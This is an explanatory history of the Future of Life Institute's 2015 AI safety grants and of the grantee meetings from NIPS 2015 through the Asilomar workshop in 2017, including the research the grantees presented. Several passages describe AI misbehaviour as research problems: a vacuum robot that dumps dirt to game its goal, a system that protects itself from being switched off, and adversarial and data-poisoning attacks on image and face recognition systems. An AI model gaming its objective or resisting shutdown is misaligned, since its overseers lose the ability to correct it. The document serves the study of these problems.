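# How the Future of Life Institute brought its 2015 AI safety grantees together, from NIPS 2015 to Asilomar 2017

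## The 2015 grants program and its reasons for holding meetings

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. In 2015 it gave grants to 37 teams for work on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) safe and beneficial. According to *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a summary on FLI's website, this was the first peer-reviewed grants program with that aim. Over the next eighteen months the project leaders, or grantees, presented their work at the main AI research conferences and then at their own two-day workshop in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. A larger FLI conference followed immediately and produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles.

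AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from doing harm, including harm that their makers never intended. FLI used the phrase "robust and beneficial". In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) explain "robust" as meaning that the benefits are guaranteed, and state the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They illustrate the difficulty with an example from a standard textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its dirt container. The best way to meet that goal is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over, so the floor never stays clean. Value alignment is the attempt to avoid such mismatches by making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values.

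Besides research results, funders of a young field often want more people to work in it, with better contacts and higher standing among their colleagues. Working towards this is called field building, and meetings are a common way to do it. A conference brings together a whole discipline or community, usually for several days. A workshop is smaller and narrower, often a day or two attached to a conference, and people bring unfinished work to it. A symposium is a set of invited talks and panels on one theme, and most attendees come to listen. Organisers use these terms loosely, and FLI's first "conference" had only 79 participants.

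### The Puerto Rico conference

That conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, paid for all of it, according to *Making a Difference*, the institute's annual report for 2015.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) arranged the days so that people would argue. The schedule in its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) has typical sessions of three hours, with a few twenty-minute talks followed by a panel. On both full days it leaves more than two hours after lunch for free time and small discussion groups on the beach, which then reported back to everyone. FLI admitted no journalists and promised that nobody would share a talk or remark without the speaker's permission. The sessions covered AI and the economy, the prospects for human-level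 AI, and law and ethics. Another session was about whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, meaning recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and each improvement makes the next one easier. Its speakers included the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla.

The meeting led to an open letter whose signatories called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and said that there were concrete directions to pursue immediately. The Future of Life Institute's letter and the longer document by Russell and colleagues that accompanied it are both titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. More than 8,000 people signed the letter, including Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI laboratory, the machine learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the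 founders of the AI company DeepMind.

Russell and colleagues drafted the longer document with input from conference attendees, and FLI then built its grants program on it. The document divides the technical work into four areas. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Validity concerns systems that have those properties but still behave in unwanted ways, as the vacuum cleaner does. Security is protection against deliberate manipulation, and control is people's ability to correct a system once it is running. The document also includes questions for economists and lawyers, such as who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone.

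Days later, on 15 January 2015, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, which had helped to organise the conference, announced that Musk was giving $10 million for a research program that FLI would run (CSER, 2015). Musk cited the open letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

The conference's group photograph shows at least 13 of the 37 people who later led funded projects, including Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). These grantees had therefore spent a weekend discussing AI safety together before there was a program to apply to.

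### How FLI chose the 37 teams

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its call for proposals on 22 January 2015, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015). Applicants submitted short summaries by 1 March, and a review panel invited some of them to submit full proposals by 17 May. Outside experts then reviewed the full proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the request for proposals, restricts the competition to work on making AI more robust or beneficial, as opposed to more capable. It gives priority to work that would still matter if AI far exceeded its 2015 abilities. FLI wanted to fund research that would otherwise not happen, so it warned that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor one for the US National Science Foundation or a corporate laboratory.

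About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, but FLI had planned to spend about $6 million. The Open Philanthropy Project, a US funder that had recently made risks from AI one of its priorities, followed the competition closely. It concluded that good proposals would go unfunded at that level and added $1,186,000. According to Open Philanthropy, its money also helped FLI fund one-year and two-year projects, which were hard to fit in because FLI had to spend Musk's contribution in equal parts over three years.

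On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 awards, about one for every eight applicants. Open Philanthropy was pleased with the choices but less pleased with parts of the process. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 stood a better chance, and Open Philanthropy thought this pressure to keep budgets low may have led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw. It thought the same pressure might also be one reason that deep learning, the method behind most of the recent advances in AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. The grantees FLI brought together at the later meetings were therefore not a cross-section of AI research.

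### What the money bought

Of the 37 awards, 32 went to research projects, one to a research centre and four to conferences and education. The amounts listed in the annual report for the research projects add up to $4,756,023. These grants ranged from $20,000, for Kaj Sotala's work on teaching AI systems human-like concepts, to $342,727, for Russell's project on value alignment. Ten were under $100,000, the approximate lower limit given in the call for proposals.

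Bostrom received $1.5 million for a centre on AI strategy and policy, more than any four of the research projects received together. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the award as a joint grant to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and to CSER at Cambridge.

FLI's website summary gives the total as $6.5 million, its annual report as $7.1 million, and its announcement of the awards, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, as "about $7 million". None of the three explains the difference, and the individual awards add up to $6,704,830, which matches none of them exactly. The highest figure may be the money available, since $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy make $7,186,000, but this is only an inference. The amounts in the list of awards were also recommendations, so the sums FLI paid may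 have differed.

The research projects varied widely. Russell, Owain Evans at Oxford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley worked on value learning, the attempt to have an AI system use people's behaviour, judgments or feedback to infer what they want. André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon University worked on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system meets its specification. Peter Asaro at the New School in New York studied legal liability for the actions of autonomous machines. Michael Webb at Stanford studied which taxes and subsidies would suit an increasingly automated economy, and Heather Roff studied human control over weapons.

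### Meetings as part of the plan

FLI planned for meetings from the start of the competition. The request for proposals lists education and outreach as a fundable subject alongside computer science, law and economics. Its examples are summer and winter schools for graduate students in AI, and symposia for journalists, policymakers and philanthropists. FLI expected very roughly 15% of the money to go to education. Recipients of ordinary research grants could also spend them on developing workshops, conferences or lecture series, and FLI asked applicants to list events among their planned outputs.

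Four awards went to conferences and education alone:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wendell Wallach (Yale) | $180,000 | Workshops on developing autonomous machines responsibly |
| Anna Salamon (Center for Applied Rationality) | $111,757 | Rationality training for AI researchers |
| Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford) | $88,050 | A summer program on rationality and cognition |
| Moshe Vardi (Rice University) | $69,000 | A summit on AI and the future of work |

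Together they received $448,807, a little under 7% of the money awarded and less than half the share FLI had expected for education. Wallach's project, run through the Hastings Center, an ethics research institute, was to hold three workshops for experts from different disciplines, followed by two public symposia and a published research plan. Vardi planned a one-day summit in Washington in spring 2017 so that policymakers and the heads of funding agencies could attend. Salamon's and Steinhardt's awards were for training in reasoning and decision-making.

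None of these was a meeting of the grantees as a group, and the request for proposals contains no plan for one. It required FLI only to monitor the grantees through their written reports. FLI added the joint sessions and the Asilomar workshop, which were consistent with the program's terms but not required by them.

### Why bring the grantees together?

Wallach's proposal gives the most direct reason for holding meetings. Wallach wrote that many groups had begun to work on parts of the problem but were often unaware of efforts in neighbouring fields. As a result, they missed chances to collaborate, overlooked gaps in their own research and repeated others' work. Wallach was seeking money for the Hastings Center workshops and so had an incentive to say they were needed, but the list of awards supports the argument. Dietterich, Percy Liang at Stanford and Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech had separate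 grants for much the same problem, getting a system to recognise when it is likely to fail. Dietterich's approach was anomaly detection, in which a system detects that an input differs from what it was trained on.

Other grantees disagreed about how to ensure that an AI system stays safe when it rewrites itself. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge proposed to build simple software agents that prove a change is safe before making it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes this difficult. It shows that a sufficiently strong and consistent proof system cannot prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent one could prove any action "safe". An agent therefore has trouble trusting the proofs of a successor that reasons as it does. Several researchers had suggested partial solutions, which Kumar wanted to implement and test. Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, thought it was a mistake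 to rely on proofs, because they depend on idealised assumptions about the world. The IDSIA team favoured systems that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that experience supports. FLI funded both projects. It did not give such disputes as a reason for holding meetings, but researchers can settle them, or at least clarify them, faster in person than through journals.

Many of the grantees were also new to the subject, as FLI intended. It told applicants that they needed no earlier publications on the topic and that it wanted to encourage researchers to enter areas where they had not had opportunities before. Open Philanthropy called the competition the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety, and hoped for experts from a variety of backgrounds. It later said it had made its own grant primarily to help the field grow.

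The people already in the field, by contrast, knew each other well. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), an earlier version of Open Philanthropy's account, discloses ties between the funder's staff and the applicants. Five applicants had links to the Future of Humanity Institute, where one staff member had worked. The director of another applicant, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shared a house with two other staff members. A specialist in program verification or labour economics who won a grant in July 2015 had no such network. The meetings were probably meant in part to provide one, although neither funder described them that way.

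The subject also had few venues of its own where people could present results. Russell and colleagues had called the research interdisciplinary "by necessity", but academic conferences are organized by discipline, so a verification expert and a lawyer would seldom have heard each other speak. The first annual International Workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society was not held until 2015, at the AAAI conference. FLI probably went to AAAI and to NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference on machine learning, because the researchers it wanted to reach were already there.

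FLI also had about $4 million of the program's money left, which it intended to spend on the areas that emerged as most promising. Hearing the grantees present and criticise one another's work would have been one way to identify them. FLI had also seen in Puerto Rico that a long weekend meeting could produce results, and CSER (2017) called the Asilomar conference a sequel to that meeting.

The main meetings were:

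- **10 December 2015, Montreal:** a symposium at NIPS on the effects of machine learning on society, which Dietterich opened.
- **February 2016, Phoenix:** the AAAI conference, with talks by several grantees.
- **4–5 January 2017, Asilomar:** the grantee workshop.
- **5–8 January 2017, Asilomar:** the Beneficial AI 2017 conference.

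## Grantee sessions at NIPS, AAAI and other research conferences

Five months after announcing the awards, FLI co-sponsored a symposium at NIPS in Montreal where three grantees spoke. In February 2016 grantees filled an afternoon at the AAAI conference in Phoenix, and more workshops followed that year. Joining existing conferences was cheaper for FLI than holding another of its own. Open Philanthropy reported that FLI planned to spend about $20,000 on travel to machine learning conferences and to the safety panels it helped to organise, whereas a new conference would cost at least $150,000.

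### The NIPS symposium

"Algorithms Among Us: The Societal Impacts of Machine Learning" ran from 3 p.m. to 9 p.m. on 10 December 2015, according to the conference's schedule entry, NeurIPS's *Algorithms Among Us*. The organisers were Adrian Weller of Cambridge, who had an FLI grant; Michael Osborne of Oxford, who studied the effects of computers on jobs; and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. In the programme, CSER's *Algorithms Among Us*, they asked machine learning researchers to consider what their work meant for privacy, employment, military robotics and legal liability. They warned that a field that stayed out of public debate could be harmed by it, as they thought genetic engineering had been.

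This was a public debate that included some grantees, and FLI did not intend it as a grantee meeting. Of the 13 speakers and panellists, only Dietterich, Liang and Bostrom led funded projects. Other grantees could contribute posters, and Conn (2015) wrote in *NIPS Symposium 2015* that the organisers would send them a call for submissions. Richard Mallah of FLI helped set up the symposium and sat on its last panel.

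The fullest accounts of the day are *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) and *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015). Conn and Krakovna were both from FLI, had worked on the event and had reason to want it to look like a success, but they recorded plenty of disagreement.

The first panel was about near-term effects. Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies the digital economy at MIT, argued beforehand that people's skills and institutions were not keeping up with technology. Ian Kerr, who works on technology law at the University of Ottawa, asked who is responsible when an AI system goes wrong. He also raised the less obvious case of a person who ignores an unreliable system's advice when that advice turns out to be right.

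Jobs remained a subject for the rest of the day. LeCun pointed out that the world had recovered from the job losses caused by the steam engine. Brynjolfsson and Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, replied that technology now changes much faster. Bostrom was unexpectedly cheerful about unemployment, noting that aristocrats, children and retired people have always managed to fill their time.

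The second panel discussed whether and when AI would reach human level. Ng had once compared worrying about this to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and this time he used Alpha Centauri instead. According to Krakovna, Ng's main argument was that even "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, cannot predict more than five years ahead, so longer forecasts are useless. Shanahan, the moderator, replied that if we know nothing about what happens after five years, we cannot rule out human-level AI within twenty.

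Shanahan's reply seems right. If long-range forecasts are worthless, so is the forecast that human-level AI is very far away, and the comparison with Alpha Centauri depends on that forecast. But his reply doesn't show that human-level AI is close, or how much effort to spend on preparing for it. Ng was in any case glad that others were working on long-term safety, and just did not want to do it himself.

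LeCun compared the path to general AI with crossing mountains in fog, where a traveller can see some of the peaks but not how many more lie behind them. He also expected AI to lack the drives that make people harm each other, and saw no reason to build in an instinct for self-preservation. This doesn't address the worry that a system might protect itself without any such instinct, because it can't achieve its goal once switched off. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had a paper formalizing that argument at the AAAI workshop two months later.

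The last panel asked what research was worth starting now if the attempt to build human-level AI might succeed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized": the media exaggerated how close the danger was, but the research problems needed more attention. Legg had a list of them:

- goal stability, or whether a system keeps its goals as it changes
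- interruptibility, or whether people can stop it
- containment, or how to run it without letting it affect the outside world
- turning thought experiments, such as those in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, into formal problems.

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* includes a paper on interruptibility by Stuart Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau, written under Bostrom's grant. It describes a way to make a learning system ignore interruptions in its training data, so that being stopped does not affect what it learns to do. There is no evidence that the symposium led to the paper, but the paper shows that Legg's list was close to what grantees were working on.

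Interpretability, the extent to which people can understand how a system reaches its results, caused another argument. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, and that better transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one setting to another, would provide this without making systems less effective. Liang answered with a separate reason for wanting interpretability, which was that researchers need to explain to the rest of the world what their systems are doing. LeCun added that even decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions, are not always as transparent as people assume. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft said the field needed a clearer definition before it could conclude anything.

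Conn concluded that the speakers disagreed mostly about when to start work on safety and hardly at all about whether to do it. That may be true, but agreeing on this required little commitment, since Ng, for example, could endorse safety research without changing any of Baidu's plans.

### The AAAI workshop and Walsh's argument

The Second International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society took place in Phoenix on 13 February 2016, just before the main AAAI conference. The morning was for submitted work and the afternoon was for the grantees. dblp's *AAAI Workshop* (2016) lists 11 published papers from the workshop. FLI counted at least two of them as products of its grants, one by Jessica Taylor on systems that settle for a good result instead of the best possible one, and one by Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville on the ways AI could become dangerous.

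According to Conn (2016), in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, the most contested talk came in the morning. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who did not have an FLI grant, argued that there might never be an intelligence explosion, or "technological singularity". *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) sets out the case in full. Walsh expected machines to exceed human intelligence in 30 or 40 years but doubted whether exponential growth would follow.

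Walsh's paper has six arguments, and the talk seems to have relied mainly on two. One is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your own ability to do it. By 2016 deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself, which still depended on human researchers. Similarly, human knowledge has grown enormously, but people find it as hard as ever to learn a new language.

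The other is diminishing returns. Suppose a system's intelligence starts at 1 and its first redesign adds 1/2. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total approaches

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

and the system can go on improving itself forever without ever doing better than double. An explosion needs gains that keep pace with the level already reached. If every redesign added 50% to the current level, ten of them would multiply it by about 58. Conn's report has these two cases mixed up, since it describes intelligence that "increases by half for each generation" as growth that is not exponential. Walsh's paper makes clear that each gain is half the previous gain.

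The sum proves that a system could improve itself endlessly without an explosion, which is enough to support Walsh's claim that one is not inevitable. It does not show whether real systems would behave this way. If each gain were 90% of the last, the system would end up at six times its starting level. Gains can also shrink and still add up without limit, as in 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

The remaining four arguments are shorter:

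- Speed alone is not enough, because a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.
- Human intelligence is one point on a wide range, and there is no reason for it to be the threshold at which runaway growth begins.
- Intelligence may have limits, as many things in physics do. Walsh accepted that human intelligence might be well below them.
- Some problems are so hard that even exponentially growing computing power would not be enough to solve them.

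Audience members objected loudly during and after the talk. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was FLI's president, made them laugh by pointing out that Walsh was saying a singularity might not happen while they were saying it might, and that these were "two perfectly consistent viewpoints". This understated the disagreement a little, because Walsh's paper calls a singularity improbable and some of the audience thought it could be likely. Tegmark concluded that while nobody is sure, it is wise to do the research and plan ahead. Like Shanahan's reply to Ng, this is a good reason to do some research, but people who disagree about the odds will still disagree about how much to do. Walsh also had worries that did not depend on an intelligence explosion, and he ended the talk by discussing weapons and lost jobs.

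Yampolskiy took up the argument in print in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), which went through all six points and came to similar conclusions, but leaned towards a singularity happening. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive". One of its answers comes from Kaj Sotala, an FLI grantee, who argued that an AI system might have better mental representations than people do, so its thinking would improve in quality as well as speed, unlike that of Walsh's dog.

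### The grantees' afternoon

FLI's tentative schedule, *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), lists 13 grantee talks after an introduction by Tegmark and Mallah on how the projects fitted together. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University and Francesca Rossi of the University of Padua were to speak on building ethical principles into AI, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon on getting AI systems to explain themselves, and Stefano Ermon of Stanford on reliable reasoning under uncertainty. The schedule allows about ten to twelve minutes for each talk, which leaves little time to debate the projects.

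The day did not go quite as planned:

| | Tentative schedule | Conn's report |
|---|---|---|
| Grantee speakers | 13 | 11 named |
| Speakers who appear in only one list | Sotala, Liang, Benja Fallenstein, Russell | Jacob Steinhardt, Nate Soares |
| Closing panel | Russell, Conitzer, David Parkes, Liang, Ermon, Rubinstein | Rossi, Soares, Dietterich, Yampolskiy, Ermon, Conitzer, Rubinstein |

Soares probably stood in for his colleague Fallenstein, who led the project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Steinhardt probably stood in for Liang, with whom he worked at Stanford, although he also had his own award. Conn's list begins with "including", so Sotala and Russell may have spoken too. The panel's membership is clearer, and it did not include Russell, Liang or Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist.

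Conn singled out two talks, by Fuxin Li and by Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne, for their immediate uses. Both concerned adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person notices nothing, but an image recognition system identifies them as something else entirely.

Li's team tried to detect these altered images, while most other work on the problem tried to make systems classify them correctly. Revathi Kumar (2016) writes in *AI Researcher Fuxin Li* that Li chose detection because there are far more possible altered images than normal ones, so no system could train on enough of them. The team's detector passes information from the network's early layers through a series of classifiers, and an attacker would have to fool every one. By September 2016 it could detect 90% of altered images, with false alarms on less than 10% of normal ones.

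That is useful, but it would be hard to rely on where attacks are rare. If an attacker altered ten images out of 10,000, the detector would catch about nine and might also flag nearly 1,000 unaltered ones. The team also found that averaging each pixel with its neighbours repaired most of the images altered in the way it had tested. It had not yet tried other kinds of attack.

*AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein* (Kumar, 2016) describes Rubinstein's work on software that a company could use to attack its own system and find the weak points. Given a photograph and a face recognition program, the software works out how to change the photograph so that the program identifies the person as someone else. It treats this as an optimisation problem, repeatedly making small changes that it calculates will move the program's answer in the desired direction, while keeping the result within set limits.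 The same approach can find ways to corrupt the data a system learns from. Rubinstein compared the job to walking around a castle looking for holes in the walls. He did not expect it to end the attacker's advantage, because an attacker needs only one weak point that the defender has missed.

The closing panel lasted about an hour and was meant to identify promising research directions. Much of it was about misuse. Someone suggested that AI could help people behave better or choose the candidate who would serve them best, and others asked how voters would know that nobody had secretly designed such a system to favour one candidate. From the audience, Judy Goldsmith asked whether an AI system should be able to feel pain, which started a long discussion of whether anyone could or should build one that did. Conn thought the panel had produced plenty of ideas for another round of grants.

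### Workshops later in 2016

Steinhardt, Liang, Dietterich and Weller then organised a new workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, with Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. FLI co-organised and sponsored it. It was held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York on 23 June 2016, one of 12 workshops that ICML (2016) listed for that day. In *CfP*, the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that has worked well will keep working when its inputs change. Steinhardt also borrowed FLI's phrase "robust and beneficial".

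At the technical day described in *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016), participants discussed how to train systems that withstand attacks on their data, how to make learning systems take account of risk, and how to guarantee that a system's behaviour meets a formal specification. They also recommended having a "red team" deliberately corrupt the data to see what breaks. Liang, an organiser and so not a neutral judge, thought the work was excellent and that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions.

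The workshop ran again on 9 December 2016, at NIPS in Barcelona. NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* confirms that this was a separate edition, and CSER, which co-sponsored it, counted 29 papers. Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016) adds value learning to the list of topics. It thanks Open Philanthropy, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence for support and does not mention FLI. The subject could therefore attract money from organisations other than FLI, though Open Philanthropy and CSER had both worked with FLI before.

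FLI co-organised and sponsored another workshop in Barcelona that day, Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems. NeurIPS lists its organisers as Andrew Wilson, Been Kim and William Herlands, none of whom led an FLI project. The workshop was about understanding what complex models such as deep neural networks have learned, a subject LeCun and Liang had disagreed on a year earlier. An account on FLI's website describes it as dealing with near-term safety, while the Reliable Machine Learning workshop also covered long-term problems.

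Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford grantee, and three colleagues organised the Ethics for Artificial Intelligence workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in New York on 9 July 2016. Lawyers and philosophers spoke alongside computer scientists. According to the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, extra money from FLI paid for bursaries for people who could not otherwise have come. FLI later listed four of the 11 talks among its grantees' publications, including one by Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan on how automated traders could behave unethically in financial markets. Walsh also presented his argument from Phoenix.

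### Evidence of effect

The Future of Life Institute's 2016 report gives three figures for workshops: 15 that the grants funded, "over 60" workshops and conferences that grantees took part in, and 87 workshops that grantees "organized and/or participated in". FLI does not explain how the figures relate, or whether it counted an event more than once when several grantees attended.

Only the figure of 15 comes close to measuring what the money added. The other figures include events that would have happened anyway. For example, FLI's page on Liang lists both the ICML workshop that Liang helped to organise and an interpretability workshop where Liang was only an invited speaker.

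FLI also reported 43 peer-reviewed papers. Its list of publications for 2016 includes a technical report from Bostrom's institute and a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so if the figure comes from that list, it is slightly too high.

When Open Philanthropy reviewed its grant a year and a half into the projects, it repeated the figures of 43 and 87, but only as a rough indication of how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety. The only workshop it praised was Steinhardt's at ICML, which it thought had been good for field building. It disclosed that Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers. It believed that the program had led researchers in neighbouring fields to think about safety and had made the subject more respectable, but it was unsure how large these benefits were. It also thought that eight of the grants had gone to people in the effective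 altruism community who would probably have done similar work without them.

Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers might present work they would have done anyway as AI safety. It named no projects, and the publications alone would not show whether this had happened. Ermon's group, for instance, published several papers on faster and more accurate methods of probabilistic inference, which have many uses outside safety. In its notes on the papers, FLI explains that such methods could also make it easier to verify what a machine learning system will do. Judging what difference a grant made would require knowing what the researchers would have done without it.

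## The grantee workshop at Asilomar, January 2017

Eighteen months after announcing the awards, FLI held a meeting devoted to the grantees' own work. They arrived at Asilomar on Tuesday 3 January 2017 for an evening reception, where they also signed up for breakout sessions, and spent the next two days on talks and discussion. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, gives the programme:

| Session | Grantee talks | Panels |
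|---|---|---|
| 4 January, morning: value learning | Russell, Rossi, Evans, Weller, Conitzer | Future directions; whether anyone will ever build human-level AI |
| 4 January, afternoon: verification, safe self-modification and complexity | Bart Selman, Ermon, Katja Grace, Critch, Ramana Kumar, Steunebrink | Future directions; how fast self-improvement might go |
| 5 January, morning: control and uncertainty | Dietterich, Veloso, Liang, Long Ouyang, Christiano, Li, Brian Ziebart | Future directions; what could go wrong with advanced AI |
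| 5 January, afternoon: governance, ethics, education and prediction | Bostrom, Wallach, Roff, Asaro, Vardi, Salamon, Christiano, Owen Cotton-Barratt | Educating safety researchers; prediction |

That makes 26 slots but 25 speakers, because Christiano had two slots. FLI had funded 37 projects, and not every speaker led one. Critch, for example, worked on the project that Fallenstein led. Some grantees who gave no talk, including Steinhardt, Yampolskiy and Daniel Weld, appear in the group photograph of the conference that followed, so they may have been at the workshop too.

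Each of the three technical sessions lasted three hours and ended with a panel in which the speakers discussed where their subject should go next. If the panels took half of that time, the speakers had between 11 and 18 minutes each, not much more than at AAAI the year before. The extra time went to discussion, both in the panels and in three one-hour breakout sessions. There was also an hour of seven "lightning talks", mostly by people without grants, such as Walsh, the sceptic from Phoenix, and Dario Amodei and Catherine Olsson of OpenAI.

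FLI published material only with the speaker's approval. Conn's page links to slides for 22 of the 26 talks but to no recordings of the panels. The closest thing to a participant's overview is Krakovna's slide set, *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, which has a line or two on each of 16 speakers. Krakovna grouped the speakers under value learning, robust self-modification, anomaly detection, and governance and policy.

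### Value learning

Russell and Evans both started from inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, a program infers from a person's actions which reward function they would maximise, on the assumption that the person is acting almost optimally. A reward function is a formula that scores how good each outcome is.

Russell's group at Berkeley, partly funded by FLI, found two faults in inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. The first fault is that the robot might come to want coffee itself, when it should only learn that the person wants it. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the person's reward. The second fault is harder to fix. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor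 teacher, because a good one would stop to show the robot where the spare beans are.

They therefore described the problem as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the reward given by the human's reward function, which only the human knows. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming in either aim.

In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A staple is worth 51 cents to the human and a paperclip 49 cents, but the robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar, and treats every split as equally likely. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

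| | Human acts as if alone | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Human makes | 2 staples, worth $1.02 | 1 of each, worth $1.00 |
| Robot's average estimate for a staple | 75 cents | 50 cents |
| Robot makes | 90 staples, worth $45.90 | 50 of each, worth $50.00 |
| Total | $46.92 | $51.00 |

If the human acts as if alone, the robot learns from the two staples only that a staple is worth between 50 cents and a dollar. The robot takes the average, 75 cents, and makes 90 staples. By making one of each instead, the human gives up two cents and gains $4.10 from the robot's better choice.

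The same arithmetic shows when teaching is worthwhile. One of each followed by 50 of each is always worth $51, whereas two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 times the value of a staple. Making one of each is therefore better if a staple is worth less than 51/92 of a dollar (about 55 cents) and, by symmetry, more than about 45 cents. The robot can do this calculation too, so when it sees one of each, it can infer that a staple's value is in that range.

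Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulation where a robot learned which parts of a grid were valuable. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach beat efficient ones on every measure. An algorithm produced the demonstrations, so the test shows that teaching helps but not that people would teach this way. In the theory, the researchers also calculate the best pair of strategies as if someone could program both players, which they concede is "clearly infeasible in reality".

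It also assumes that the human knows the reward function and acts sensibly on it. Evans worked on what happens when people don't. *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* (Evans 2017) uses the example of someone who smokes every week but wishes to quit. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats mistakes as random noise, so it would take the regular smoking as evidence that the person wants to smoke. According to Evans, this inference can be arbitrarily wrong in simple, everyday problems involving procrastination or temptation, but a modified method can recover what the person really prefers.

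*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) modified it by building the biases into the model. One of these is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of *d* days counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its value. By this formula, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 after 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 after 30 days as $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind on day 30.

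Their program models many possible people, each with a different combination of tastes, beliefs and biases, and calculates how likely each would be to act as observed. Some of these people foresee their own weakness and some do not. In one test, a person ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoided the donut shop. Despite the extra donut meal, the program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because a detour to avoid temptation makes sense only for someone who would rather not give in.

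When Evans and colleagues showed 50 people the same three trips, 54% chose the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the true split could easily be even. The result suggests that people do not just count choices, but it is weak support for the program's answer, and even strong agreement with human guesses would not prove the program right. The person might also have taken the detour because they were heading for a noodle shop and did not know it was closed. Evans told the Future of Life Institute in 2018 that one result of the project was "realizing that this is very difficult".

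Evans's talk also covered a more direct form of human control, in which a person watches a system learn by trial and error, blocks any catastrophic action before it happens and gives the system a large penalty. A second program learns from these interventions and eventually takes over the person's job. Evans listed two unsolved problems: the amount of human effort required, and whether the second program would recognise dangers unlike those it had seen.

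Krakovna described Rossi's approach as specifying ethical laws through constraints, which rule out some actions however much reward they would bring. Conitzer looked for patterns in people's ethical decisions, to build into AI systems. Both approaches partly avoid the smoker problem because they don't infer values from everyday behaviour, and people can condemn what they themselves do. But someone has to write Rossi's constraints in advance, and they won't cover any case that person forgets. Conitzer's method needs people's moral judgments to be reasonably consistent, and Weller was working on whether their moral concepts could be made more consistent.

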